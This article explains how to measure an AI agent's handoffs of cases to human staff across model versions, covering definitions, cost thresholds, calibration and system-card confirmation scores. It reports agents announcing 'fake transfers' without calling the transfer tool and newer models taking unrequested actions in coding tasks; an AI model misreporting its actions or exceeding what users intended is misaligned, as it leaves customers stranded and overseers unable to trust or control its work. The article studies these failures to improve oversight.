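# Tracking an AI agent's willingness to hand cases to humans across model versions

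## What counts as handing a case to a human, and what a model change can alter

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, so it can look up records, issue refunds or change code as well as produce text. Companies use agents to answer customers, process claims, review software and sort medical questions. Few companies want the agent to finish every case, because law, company policy or expert judgement reserves some decisions for people. The agent has to recognise when to make a handoff, which means passing a case, or a decision within it, to a human. Researchers also call this escalation or deferral.

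How readily an agent hands cases to humans depends on its instructions and its underlying model, and providers release new models every few months. An agent that sent the right cases to staff in March may keep some of them in June, even with the same instructions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that every tool call, reply or committed change is also a decision to act without asking a person first.

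### A half-flown trip

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents in a simulated airline. A language model plays the customers. The agent gets a policy document, tools that read and change a booking database, and a tool called `transfer_to_human_agents`.

Suppose a customer has flown from New York to Seattle and wants to cancel the flight home for a partial refund. The agent asks for the user ID, the reservation number and the reason. It opens the reservation and finds that the customer has already taken the outbound flight. The airline's policy lets the agent cancel only a whole trip, and only if no part of it has been flown. Once a passenger has used any segment, "the agent cannot help and transfer is needed". So the agent calls the transfer tool, tells the customer, and stops. A member of staff then decides on the refund.

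This is a must-hand-over case, meaning that policy, law or expert judgement requires a human to decide it. It is also easy to get wrong because, according to the policy, the booking software does not check the cancellation rules. A model that overlooks the used flight, or makes an exception for the customer, could probably cancel the trip without getting an error message.

A different customer wants to add a passenger to an existing booking. Under the policy, not even a human agent can change the number of passengers, so the AI agent should refuse. This is a routine case, meaning one the agent is expected to finish without a human, even though the customer leaves unhappy.

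### Six ways to treat the same case

Agents do many things that look a little like asking for help. The table applies six of them to the half-flown trip.

| What the agent does | Name | Who decides about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the transfer tool and leaves the case to staff | Handoff | A member of staff |
| Asks which of two reservations the customer means, then carries on | Clarifying question | The agent |
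| Lists the cancellation and the amount, and waits for a yes | Confirmation request | Whoever answers, for that one action |
| Declines to cancel and ends the conversation | Refusal | The agent, and the answer is no |
| Says it does not know whether the fare is refundable, and leaves it there | Abstention | Nobody |
| Cancels, and adds that the customer may want to check with the airline | Disclaimer | The agent |

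Only the handoff reliably puts a human in charge of the decision. The confirmation request comes closest and causes the most confusion, because its effect depends largely on who confirms. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to *τ-bench*, requires the agent to list the details of any cancellation, return or exchange and get an explicit yes from the customer. This protects the customer from a mistaken order, but it doesn't safeguard decisions the company has reserved for its staff, since customers will readily approve their own refunds.

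Even when staff give the approval, they depend on what the agent shows them. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an approval request should name the specific action and its key details, so that the person authorises something concrete rather than clicking through a vague warning. The approver also may not be a person. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a pause in which "a person or policy" approves or rejects a sensitive action, and on 30 October 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog* added an option for a model to approve or deny some of these requests. If a log doesn't record who gave each approval, automated approvals will be counted as human ones.

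Clarifying questions leave the agent in charge. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a set of rules for work that people and agents share, gives the example of a customer who has two active orders and mentions cancelling one. The agent asks a human a question with fixed options, sets a default in case no answer comes in time, and then completes the task. Asking is sensible, and *AgentAbstain* (2026) treats it as the correct response when a request lacks a necessary detail, because anything the agent produced would be a guess. But the half-flown trip still needs a human decision, no matter how many good questions the agent asks. If a new model asks more questions and transfers fewer cases, the questions do not make up for the lost transfers.

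*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) prompts a model to abstain when the question is clear enough but it lacks the knowledge to answer. Whether the case then reaches a human depends on the surrounding software. Under *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a coordinating program records the abstention and opens an escalation to the right person or group. Without that program, the customer gets neither an answer nor help from a human.

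The grading instructions in *MemComposer* (2026) describe a "fake transfer", in which the agent announces that it is transferring the customer but never calls the transfer tool. On the half-flown trip, the customer would wait for a colleague who doesn't know anyone is waiting. Evaluators should therefore count tool calls and ignore the agent's announcements. In a commercial system, the call also passes on the case. The handoff tool in Twilio's *Escalate to a human agent*, for instance, packages the context of the conversation for the person who takes over. Careful evaluators would also check that the case reached somebody's queue and that the agent then stopped acting on it.

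Common test scores can blur these distinctions. Yao and colleagues score an agent mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one, and the transfer tool does not change the database. On the half-flown trip, transferring the customer and flatly refusing both leave the booking as it was, so the comparison cannot distinguish them. Scoring with a second language model can be inconsistent. In telephone-support tests for *MM-tau-p²* (2026), an agent traced a fault to a locked SIM card, which it could not unlock, and correctly transferred the customer. Judges built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 marked such conversations as a success on one run and a failure on another.

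Who starts the handoff also matters. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 11,069 chats that an AI agent handled under human supervision on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace in August 2024. Humans took over in 65% of them. Monitoring software triggered the takeover in 44.1% of all chats because the customer's problem exceeded the agent's abilities, and in another 8.6% because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Supervisors stepped in on their own judgement in 12.3%. None of these categories records a request for help from the agent, so the 65% measures the behaviour of the monitor and the supervisors rather than the model's willingness to hand over.

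### Four outcomes, and a rate that hides them

Once it is clear which cases need a human, and what counts as a handoff, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Agent hands the case to a human | Agent keeps the case |
|---|---|---|
| Must-hand-over case | Correct handoff | Missed handoff |
| Routine case | Needless handoff | Correctly kept |

"Keeps" covers everything in the earlier table except a real handoff, so a refusal on a must-hand-over case counts as a missed handoff. The agent may still give the wrong answer on a case it was right to keep, but that is a separate problem.

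Two figures summarise the table. The handoff rate is the share of all cases that the agent hands over. Handoff recall is the share of must-hand-over cases that it hands over:

$$\text{handoff rate} = \frac{\text{correct handoffs} + \text{needless handoffs}}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{handoff recall} = \frac{\text{correct handoffs}}{\text{must-hand-over cases}}$$

The handoff rate is easy to measure because it requires no judgement about which cases needed a human. But it can stay the same while the agent gets much worse. If 100 of 1,000 cases need a human, a version that hands over exactly those 100 has a handoff rate of 10%, and so does a later version that hands over 100 of the other cases instead.

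| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct handoffs, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Missed handoffs | 10 | 40 |
| Needless handoffs, out of 900 | 60 | 90 |
| Handoff rate | 15% | 15% |
| Handoff recall | 90% | 60% |

Staff receive 150 cases from either model. If they look closely, they may notice that more of the cases are trivial. They will not notice the 30 extra cases that should have come and didn't, because a missed handoff produces no ticket. Somebody has to look through the cases the agent kept to find them.

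*XYEval* (2026), a study of how agents respond to misguided requests, includes an example of a needless handoff. A customer demands compensation for flights that, according to the airline's records, landed successfully. The agent says that policy forbids the refund. The customer insists and asks for a supervisor, and the agent gives in and transfers the conversation. The same transfer would be correct, however, if the airline's policy gave every customer a human on request.

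*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sorts fraud, scam and payment-dispute reports for the bank NatWest. A separate component, also a language model, decides when a customer should leave the automated chat, for instance because of signs of vulnerability. The paper reports recall and precision above 90% for this component, where precision is the share of handoffs that were necessary. By comparison, precision in the worked example falls from 60% to 40%. The NatWest figures are encouraging, but they come from tests with set trigger phrases, and a customer who needs a specialist may never use one.

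Readers who compare published figures should check what the rows stand for. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which deals with content moderation, has a very similar table, but it divides cases by whether the model's answer was correct and counts trusting a correct answer as the positive result. Recall in that table is the share of correct answers that the system trusted, which is nearly the opposite of handoff recall. The two tables can also disagree about a single case. A model might work out exactly what the half-flown passenger deserves, and the airline's policy would still reserve the decision for staff. (Deciding which cases belong in the must-hand-over row usually means weighing the cost of an error against the cost of a person's time, which the next section takes up.)

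Neither figure measures timing. A new model could hand over the same cases as the old one, but ten messages later, and its recall would not change. In the Alibaba experiment, takeovers for emotional reasons tended to come late in the chat, and customers rated those chats 0.93 points lower, on a five-point scale, than comparable chats that humans handled throughout. When supervisors stepped in on their own judgement, usually earlier, the drop was 0.52 points. Takeovers for technical reasons also came early and brought no detectable drop. These groups differ in more than timing, so Wang and colleagues cannot attribute the whole gap to delay.

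### What can move the figures

When the figures change after a model upgrade, the natural suspect is the model. It is one of six.

1. The model's weights, meaning the numbers that training fixes and that make one model different from another. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a prediction task, told them how accurate a prediction of that kind tends to be, and asked whether to act on it or escalate. They summarised each model by its implicit threshold, the accuracy level at which it hands over half of its cases. For GPT-5-mini this was 53% and for GPT-5-nano 91%, with the same prompts. The thresholds are rough, since they come from straight lines through noisy data, but a 38-point gap between two members of one model family is hard to put down to noise. (A later section covers shifts from one release to the next.)

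2. The provider's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. A company that calls a model directly writes its own. A company that buys a finished agent also gets the provider's, which the provider can edit. On 16 April 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company told its coding agent to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. Those tests concerned the quality of the work and not handoffs, but it is easy to see how a word limit might discourage an agent from stopping to explain a doubt.

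3. Reasoning effort, the amount of working-out that the model does before it answers. Providers choose a default, and the default moves. Anthropic lowered it in Claude Code from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and reversed the change on 7 April. More effort need not mean more caution. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju switched on extended thinking in the model Qwen3.5-9B, it made better predictions and escalated less. Its choices about when to escalate matched their cost rule 61.9% of the time, against 62.0% before.

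4. The harness, meaning the software around the model, including its instructions, tools, permissions and memory. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after an hour away. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, and the agent went on working while it lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. An agent in that state could easily forget a reason for caution that it had found ten steps before. Harness faults can also be much cruder. If the transfer tool stops working, real handoffs fall to zero whatever the model tries to do.

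5. The written policy. If the airline decides that its agent may cancel half-flown trips worth less than $200, some must-hand-over cases become routine overnight, and an agent that behaves exactly as before starts to produce needless handoffs. Providers revise their own policies too. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced changes to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, including a new section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Later models may follow it.

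6. The mix of incoming cases. At Alibaba, a sorting step upstream let the agent handle only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the experiment. Loosen such a filter and harder cases arrive.

A change in the mix of cases can greatly alter the handoff rate and precision, even when the agent treats each kind of case as it did before. In the worked example, the old model hands over 90% of must-hand-over cases and about 7% of routine ones. If 200 of the 1,000 cases now needed a human, it would hand over 180 of those and about 53 of the other 800. The handoff rate would rise from 15% to 23% and precision from 60% to 77%, while recall would stay at 90%. Recall and the share of routine cases handed over both hold steady when the proportions change, provided the cases within each row stay about as hard as they were, which is the main reason to track them.

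### Model names that stay fixed, and names that move

To find out whether the model is the cause, a company first has to know which model it was running, which is harder than it sounds.

A pinned version is a model that the provider promises not to change before retiring it. An alias is a name that the provider can point to different versions over time, often the newest. The two can look alike. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-6` is pinned even though its name contains no date. But `claude-sonnet-4-5`, from the generation before, is an alias for the latest dated release of that version, and customers who want the pinned model have to write `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. In October 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release and recommended specific versions for live applications.

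Other providers' aliases jump between model generations. Google maintains names that automatically point to its latest stable model. A copy of its release notes at Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows that `gemini-flash-latest` switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, the day that model came out. A refund agent built on that name changed models without any action by the company using it. OpenAI's equivalent, `chat-latest`, follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* has entries for it on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. The name referred to the latest "Instant" model up to June and, from August, to the latest model available to paying subscribers. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

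A silent change is a change in behaviour without a new version name or notice to the customer. It can happen even to a pinned version, because the weights are only part of what produces an answer. Anthropic promises not to change the weights, but it doesn't promise the same for the systems that serve them, such as the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic that picks each word. It acknowledges that updates to these systems occasionally cause minor differences under the same version name.

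Some model changes are announced but don't come with a new model name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded the models' understanding of images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The fix would hardly have affected an agent that handles airline bookings, but an agent that judges photographs of broken goods might have begun to settle claims that it used to pass to staff because it could not make out the picture. Teams could learn of the fix from the changelog, but not from the model's name.

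The Claude Code episode shows the same gap from the customer's side. The model names did not change and the direct API was unaffected, so a check on either would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic announced the lower reasoning effort in a message inside the product, but could not announce the memory bug because it did not know about it.

Providers also retire pinned versions. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI gives developers who used its older image models six months, from 2 June to 1 December 2026, to move to a replacement. In its *API Overview*, OpenAI tells customers to expect behaviour to differ between versions, and to pin a version and run their own evaluations. Providers can retire the harness as well. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, which many companies had built agents on, and it scheduled its Agent Builder to close on 30 November.

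## Working out which cases the agent should hand over

Suppose a refund agent handed over 15% of its cases in March and 10% in June. Whether the drop is an improvement depends on how many cases it should have handed over. Law or company policy determines whether to hand over some cases, such as the half-flown trip. For the rest, the company has to weigh the harm a mistake could do against the time a person would spend on the case.

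### A threshold from two costs

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent would decide a case correctly, $c_l$ the cost of a human review, and $c_w$ the cost of an error that nobody catches. Assume for the moment that the reviewer is always right.

1. Handing the case over costs $c_l$.
2. Keeping it costs nothing if the agent is right and $c_w$ if it is wrong, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_w$.
3. Handing over is cheaper when $c_l < (1-p)\,c_w$, which rearranges to

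$$p < 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

With a 5 euro review and a 100 euro error, the threshold is 95%. Keeping a case that the agent has a 90% chance of getting right costs 10 euros on average, twice the price of a review. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a review still costs 5 euros, a 20 euro error gives a threshold of 75% and a 1,000 euro error gives 99.5%, so an agent that handles both small refunds and large claims needs more than one threshold.

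Even a single yes-or-no decision can need two confidence thresholds. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. In their illustrative scenario, a missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. A prediction of a safe day should therefore have at least 99% confidence before anyone acts on it without a review, while a prediction of a warm day needs only 67%. An insurer could reason the same way about wrongly paying a claim and wrongly denying one.

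The rule dates back at least to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which described how a pattern-recognition system should best decide whether to classify an input or reject it. In the version summarized by Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), rejecting an input carries a constant penalty $c$, and the system should predict only when its confidence is at least $1-c$.

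### What overconfidence costs

The agent has at best an estimate of $p$. Suppose that estimate is always 5 points too high. The agent still hands over a case whenever its estimate is below 95%, but that now means the true chance is below 90%. If its true chance of being right is 92%, it estimates 97% and keeps the case, at an expected cost of 8 euros instead of 5.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of such a bias, in either direction. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, shows that with the right threshold, the extra cost per case is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the estimated and the true chance. In the example, that is 100 × 0.05, or 5 euros. Shaikh's limit is for small models that pass work to larger ones, but the same algebra applies to human reviewers.

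Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence. A needless handoff wastes at most the 5 euros that the review costs, no matter how underconfident the agent is. But an agent that is overconfident by 20 points keeps cases it has a 76% chance of getting right, at an expected cost of 24 euros each.

Real biases are also less uniform than a constant 5 points. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. An agent with this bias would keep hard cases and hand over easy ones, yet its handoff rate might look about right. Agents can also be overconfident midway through long tasks, which is often when they should be deciding whether to get help. Halfway through the tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents reported an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the attempts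 succeeded.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence is useful for ranking cases, but needs recalibrating before it can be used as a probability. A company can recalibrate it by collecting the cases where the model's stated confidence was 90% and counting how many it got right. The company will probably have to repeat this for every new model, because providers seldom supply calibration figures. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports of major releases after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration metrics in any.

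### A better model should hand over less

In an example with 1,000 cases and the same costs as before, the old model has a 98% chance of being right on 700 cases and a 90% chance on the other 300. It should hand over the 300. The new model has a 97% chance of being right on 200 of those 300 and is otherwise the same.

| | Cases handed over | Expected cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
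| Old model | 300 | €1,400 | €1,500 | €2,900 |
| New model, same handoffs | 300 | €1,400 | €1,500 | €2,900 |
| New model, fewer handoffs | 100 | €2,000 | €500 | €2,500 |

The handoff rate should fall from 30% to 10%. If it stays at 30%, the company gains nothing from the better model. With the correct fall, the expected number of errors is 20 instead of 14, because the agent decides more cases. Someone who tracked only the number of errors would wrongly conclude that the upgrade had failed.

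None of this works unless the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly alone, and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its answers, and Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. Presumably Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. A company therefore cannot work out the right handoff rate for a new model from its accuracy score.

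### The thresholds that models have by default

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured at what point eight models hand a case to a human when nobody tells them how serious an error would be. Using five datasets of recorded human decisions, they had the models predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer would rate higher, and whom people would save in a self-driving-car dilemma. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what people had decided.

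Each test took two turns. In the first, the model read the scenario and made a prediction with a one-sentence reason. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a human. The scenario usually came with an accuracy signal, a sentence on how well a simple statistical rule did on cases of that kind, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had their loans approved. The researchers varied this number to see how each model's handoffs changed with the accuracy it had reason to expect.

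The study ran 250 scenarios per condition, plotted the handoff rate against accuracy, and fitted a straight line for each model. A model's implicit threshold, $p^*$, is the accuracy at which its line crosses a 50% handoff rate. Solving the cost rule for the cost of an error shows that this threshold would be justified if an error cost as much as $1/(1-p^*)$ reviews.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
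|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

For the last two, the line was still above 50% at perfect accuracy. In the example where an error costs 100 euros, as much as 20 reviews, six of the eight models would hand over too little by default and two too much. The single number also makes the models look better than they are. An ideal agent would switch abruptly from handing over everything to handing over nothing, but these curves sloped, and some went up and down.

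The self-driving dilemmas were an exception. Six models took that test; OpenAI's content filters blocked its two models. The six handed over between 68% and 100% of the dilemmas, and the accuracy signal made little difference. That seems sensible, since whom a car should save is not a question that statistics can answer.

To infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy, the researchers removed the signal, measured the handoff rate again, and found the accuracy that had produced the same rate when the signal was present. By this indirect measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated when cases were pooled, with an implied estimate of 80% against a true accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments.

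The study compared models side by side and did not follow any of them through successive releases, so it can't show how far a typical upgrade moves the threshold. The Qwen and GPT-5 pairs differ in size. The Llama pair spans two generations, and its threshold fell from over 100% to 92%, but the two models also differ in architecture, and a rough straight-line fit might produce a gap of that size. The results do show that swapping one model for another under the same prompts can move the threshold by 25 or 38 points, and that knowing the family or size doesn't help predict the direction. Live agents, however, work under different conditions, because nobody stops them after each step to ask whether they want to hand over.

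### Telling the model what an error costs

An obvious remedy is to state the costs in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as handing over, so a model should hand over when its chance of being right is below 75%. They counted how often each model made the lower-cost choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
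| Costs in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The paper's introduction says that stating the costs has no effect by itself, which is roughly true of Qwen3.5-9B but not of GPT-5-mini. Both models did best when they were told the costs and given extra reasoning, although the runs with extra reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of a handoff. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data. When the researchers removed the signal, the score fell to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% at the four-to-one cost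 ratio, because the model made up an accuracy figure, usually one that was too high. It had learned the arithmetic but not how to estimate its own accuracy, which matters because few real cases come with an accuracy figure.

Research on abstention gives more reason for doubt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain, and raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models, including GPT-5-mini, abstained about as rarely as before. The researchers then applied the correct threshold for abstaining to each model's reported confidence. On a very hard exam with high penalties, this improved the scores of all ten models they listed. All ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering, and several scored well below it, as one would expect if the reported confidences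 were too high.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found much the same in 11 leading models of the time, which typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. When they trained a small model with such a penalty, its wrong answers on competition mathematics fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, but it declined to answer 34% of the problems.

A model may well be readier to hand a question to a person than to abstain, since abstaining leaves it unanswered. GPT-5-mini responded to costs in the handoff test, where it had an accuracy figure and a separate turn to decide. But *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found a similar weakness when it tested whether four models would check for problems before a deployment. The models checked more when the possible harm was severe and less when checking was expensive, but raising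 the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed how often they checked by at most 21 percentage points. Under the cost rule, making an error seven times as likely has the same effect as making it seven times as expensive.

To avoid relying on the model's judgement about when to hand over a case, a company can have the harness compare a recalibrated confidence score with the threshold. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a test on legal questions, found that this is easier with models built to return probabilities, because the user can move the threshold, whereas a model that only writes text had a single built-in tendency to abstain. If the threshold sits in the harness, a new model can still distort the confidence scores, but it can't change the threshold, which reflects how serious the company considers an error.

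### When nobody can price an error

Nobody has put a reliable euro figure on missing a sign of distress in a customer's message. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, raise the same difficulty for an autopilot that must decide when to return control to the driver. They use selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer. The user sets a maximum error rate for the cases the model keeps, and an algorithm finds the confidence threshold that meets it while keeping as many cases as possible. With one image classifier, they could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, an error rate below 1% while the model still classified more than 78% of the images.

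The opposite approach suits a company whose staff can review only a limited number of cases a day. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes this approach as fixing the share of cases the model keeps, then minimising the errors among them.

Both methods can mislead anyone who replaces models. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee applies only to the classifier and the kind of cases used to set the threshold, so it no longer holds when the model changes. An error target is also an average, so an agent that is almost always right on easy cases can meet a 2% target while keeping some cases that it gets right little more than half the time. A company that knows even roughly what errors on those cases could cost should set a separate limit for them.

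### When the reviewer is wrong or tired

So far the human has been infallible. If the reviewer is right with probability $q$, a handoff costs $c_l + (1-q)\,c_w$, and Shaikh's version of the threshold becomes

$$p < q - \frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

If the reviewer is right 97% of the time, the threshold in the example drops from 95% to 92%. The overconfident agent is then no longer wrong to keep the 92% case, because keeping it and handing it over both have an expected cost of 8 euros. Handing it over costs 5 euros for the review plus 3 euros for the reviewer's expected errors.

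People are good at some cases and bad at others, so a reviewer's overall accuracy isn't quite the right figure either. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer to deal with this. The method trains a model to improve the final decisions of the model and the human together, rather than training it alone and handing over the cases where it is uncertain. The paper's example is a model that is poor at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the call despite its uncertainty. Mozannar and Sontag later derived a training method whose ideal solution is to defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right, ignoring the cost of the expert's time. An off-the-shelf language model has had no such training with a particular company's staff, so any tendency it has to hand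 over cases formed without information about how good those people are.

Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer who improves over the first few cases and then tires, so that each further handoff makes later ones a little less useful. The fatigue was simulated, so the size of the effect in a real claims office is unknown.

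Yu and colleagues show that when more cases fall below the threshold than staff can review, the company should hand over those with the largest expected saving. These may not be the cases the agent is least sure about. With a perfect reviewer, handing over a case saves 5 euros if the agent has a 90% chance of being right and an error costs 100 euros, but 25 euros if the agent has a 97% chance of being right and an error costs 1,000 euros.

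### Decisions that belong to a person

The half-flown trip doesn't fit the formula, because the airline reserves that decision for its staff however likely the model is to get it right. The same applies when the law entitles someone to a human decision, or when a company has promised a human to anyone who asks. The person is owed a human decision-maker as well as a correct answer. Expressing this as a very large penalty for errors would only tempt somebody to revise the number later.

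It makes sense to list these cases first and apply the cost rule to the rest. The division also matters when a company compares two versions of a model. Reserved cases stay the same whichever model is running, so greater accuracy doesn't excuse a new version for handing over fewer of them. When the model changes, the company needs to review the cases it put on the must-hand-over list because the old model often got them wrong. If it doesn't update the list, a better model will appear to have lost handoff recall because it can now handle cases that its predecessor couldn't.

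### Fewer handoffs or more

For the cases that remain, there is a serious argument for fewer handoffs. Each one takes up a reviewer's time, may tire them and keeps a customer waiting, and it may not improve the decision. In Yu and colleagues' river study, the model was right about 93% of the time on the days the system sent for review. A reviewer with 90% accuracy would have made the final decisions worse. As models improve, reviewers have to keep getting better at the hardest cases to be worth consulting.

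The argument for more handoffs is mainly that nobody knows $p$ well. Models are often overconfident, especially on hard cases, and overconfidence can do more harm at worst than underconfidence. An agent can also repeat one misunderstanding across thousands of cases before anybody notices, so a case-by-case estimate understates the losses from its errors. The company that chooses the threshold pays for every review, while its customers may bear much of the loss from an error. If they do, a threshold based only on the company's own losses will be too low.

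That second argument is the stronger one just after a model change, when the old calibration records no longer apply, but only if reviewers can handle the cases they are sent. Yu and colleagues tested a cautious fallback that sent unfamiliar cases to a human. At ten new river stations, it flagged all of the days for review. It had the lowest cost of any policy at eight of those stations when reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time, but lost that advantage when those conditions didn't hold.

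## How agents' requests for human help have changed between releases

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared models side by side, but a company that upgrades usually moves from one release to the next in the same family. The few published tests of such upgrades variously measure whether the agent asks for approval, asks for missing information, or transfers a customer to staff. A new model can do one of these more often and another less often than its predecessor.

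### Approval before risky actions

The longest record is of confirmation requests. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works in a web browser by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. Before OpenAI added safeguards, the model made 13 mistakes on 100 typical tasks. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI then had the model ask the user before completing a purchase, sending an email or doing anything else with outside effects. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, averaged over 607 tasks and 20 kinds of risky action. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

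Later cards give separate scores for financial transactions, high-stakes communication and a general category. The table puts the Operator figure beside those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). Sol, Terra and Luna are the large, medium and small versions of GPT-5.6.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
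|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 92% across all categories | | |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The change in scores from Operator to GPT-5.2 means little, because OpenAI changed the categories and the later system cards don't give the number of tasks behind the scores. Operator also refused some high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions, so it had no reason to ask about those. By April 2026, OpenAI was putting a confirmation policy in the system message, which developers using the API could replace with their own. The newer scores measure how well a model follows a written rule about when to ask, so a company with a different rule, or none, can't assume it will get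 the same results.

From GPT-5.2 onwards the scores hardly change. Most are too close to 100% to rise much, and a fall of two points is easy to overlook. But for an agent that makes 10,000 purchases, a fall from 100% to 98% would mean 200 purchases that nobody approved. Without the number of tasks, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether such a fall is more than chance. The July card gives exactly the same twelve scores for the four older models as the April card. OpenAI says its comparison values come from recent snapshots, so either those models score very consistently or OpenAI reused the old scores.

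A stable score on the confirmation test is weak evidence that nothing changed. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within two points of GPT-5.5 on that test. But the GPT-5.6 card also reports that in coding tasks the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, though the rates were low. These findings don't conflict, because they come from different kinds of work, but a company that looked only at the confirmation scores would have missed the change in coding tasks.

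OpenAI also changed how it encouraged caution. It had added instructions to earlier models' prompts to stop them from overwriting users' work. For GPT-5.6, it tried to train this caution into the model so that it could work more independently without those instructions. Sol scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5, and both scored 0.44 on a stricter measure that also required a correct result.

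### Counting harm instead of questions

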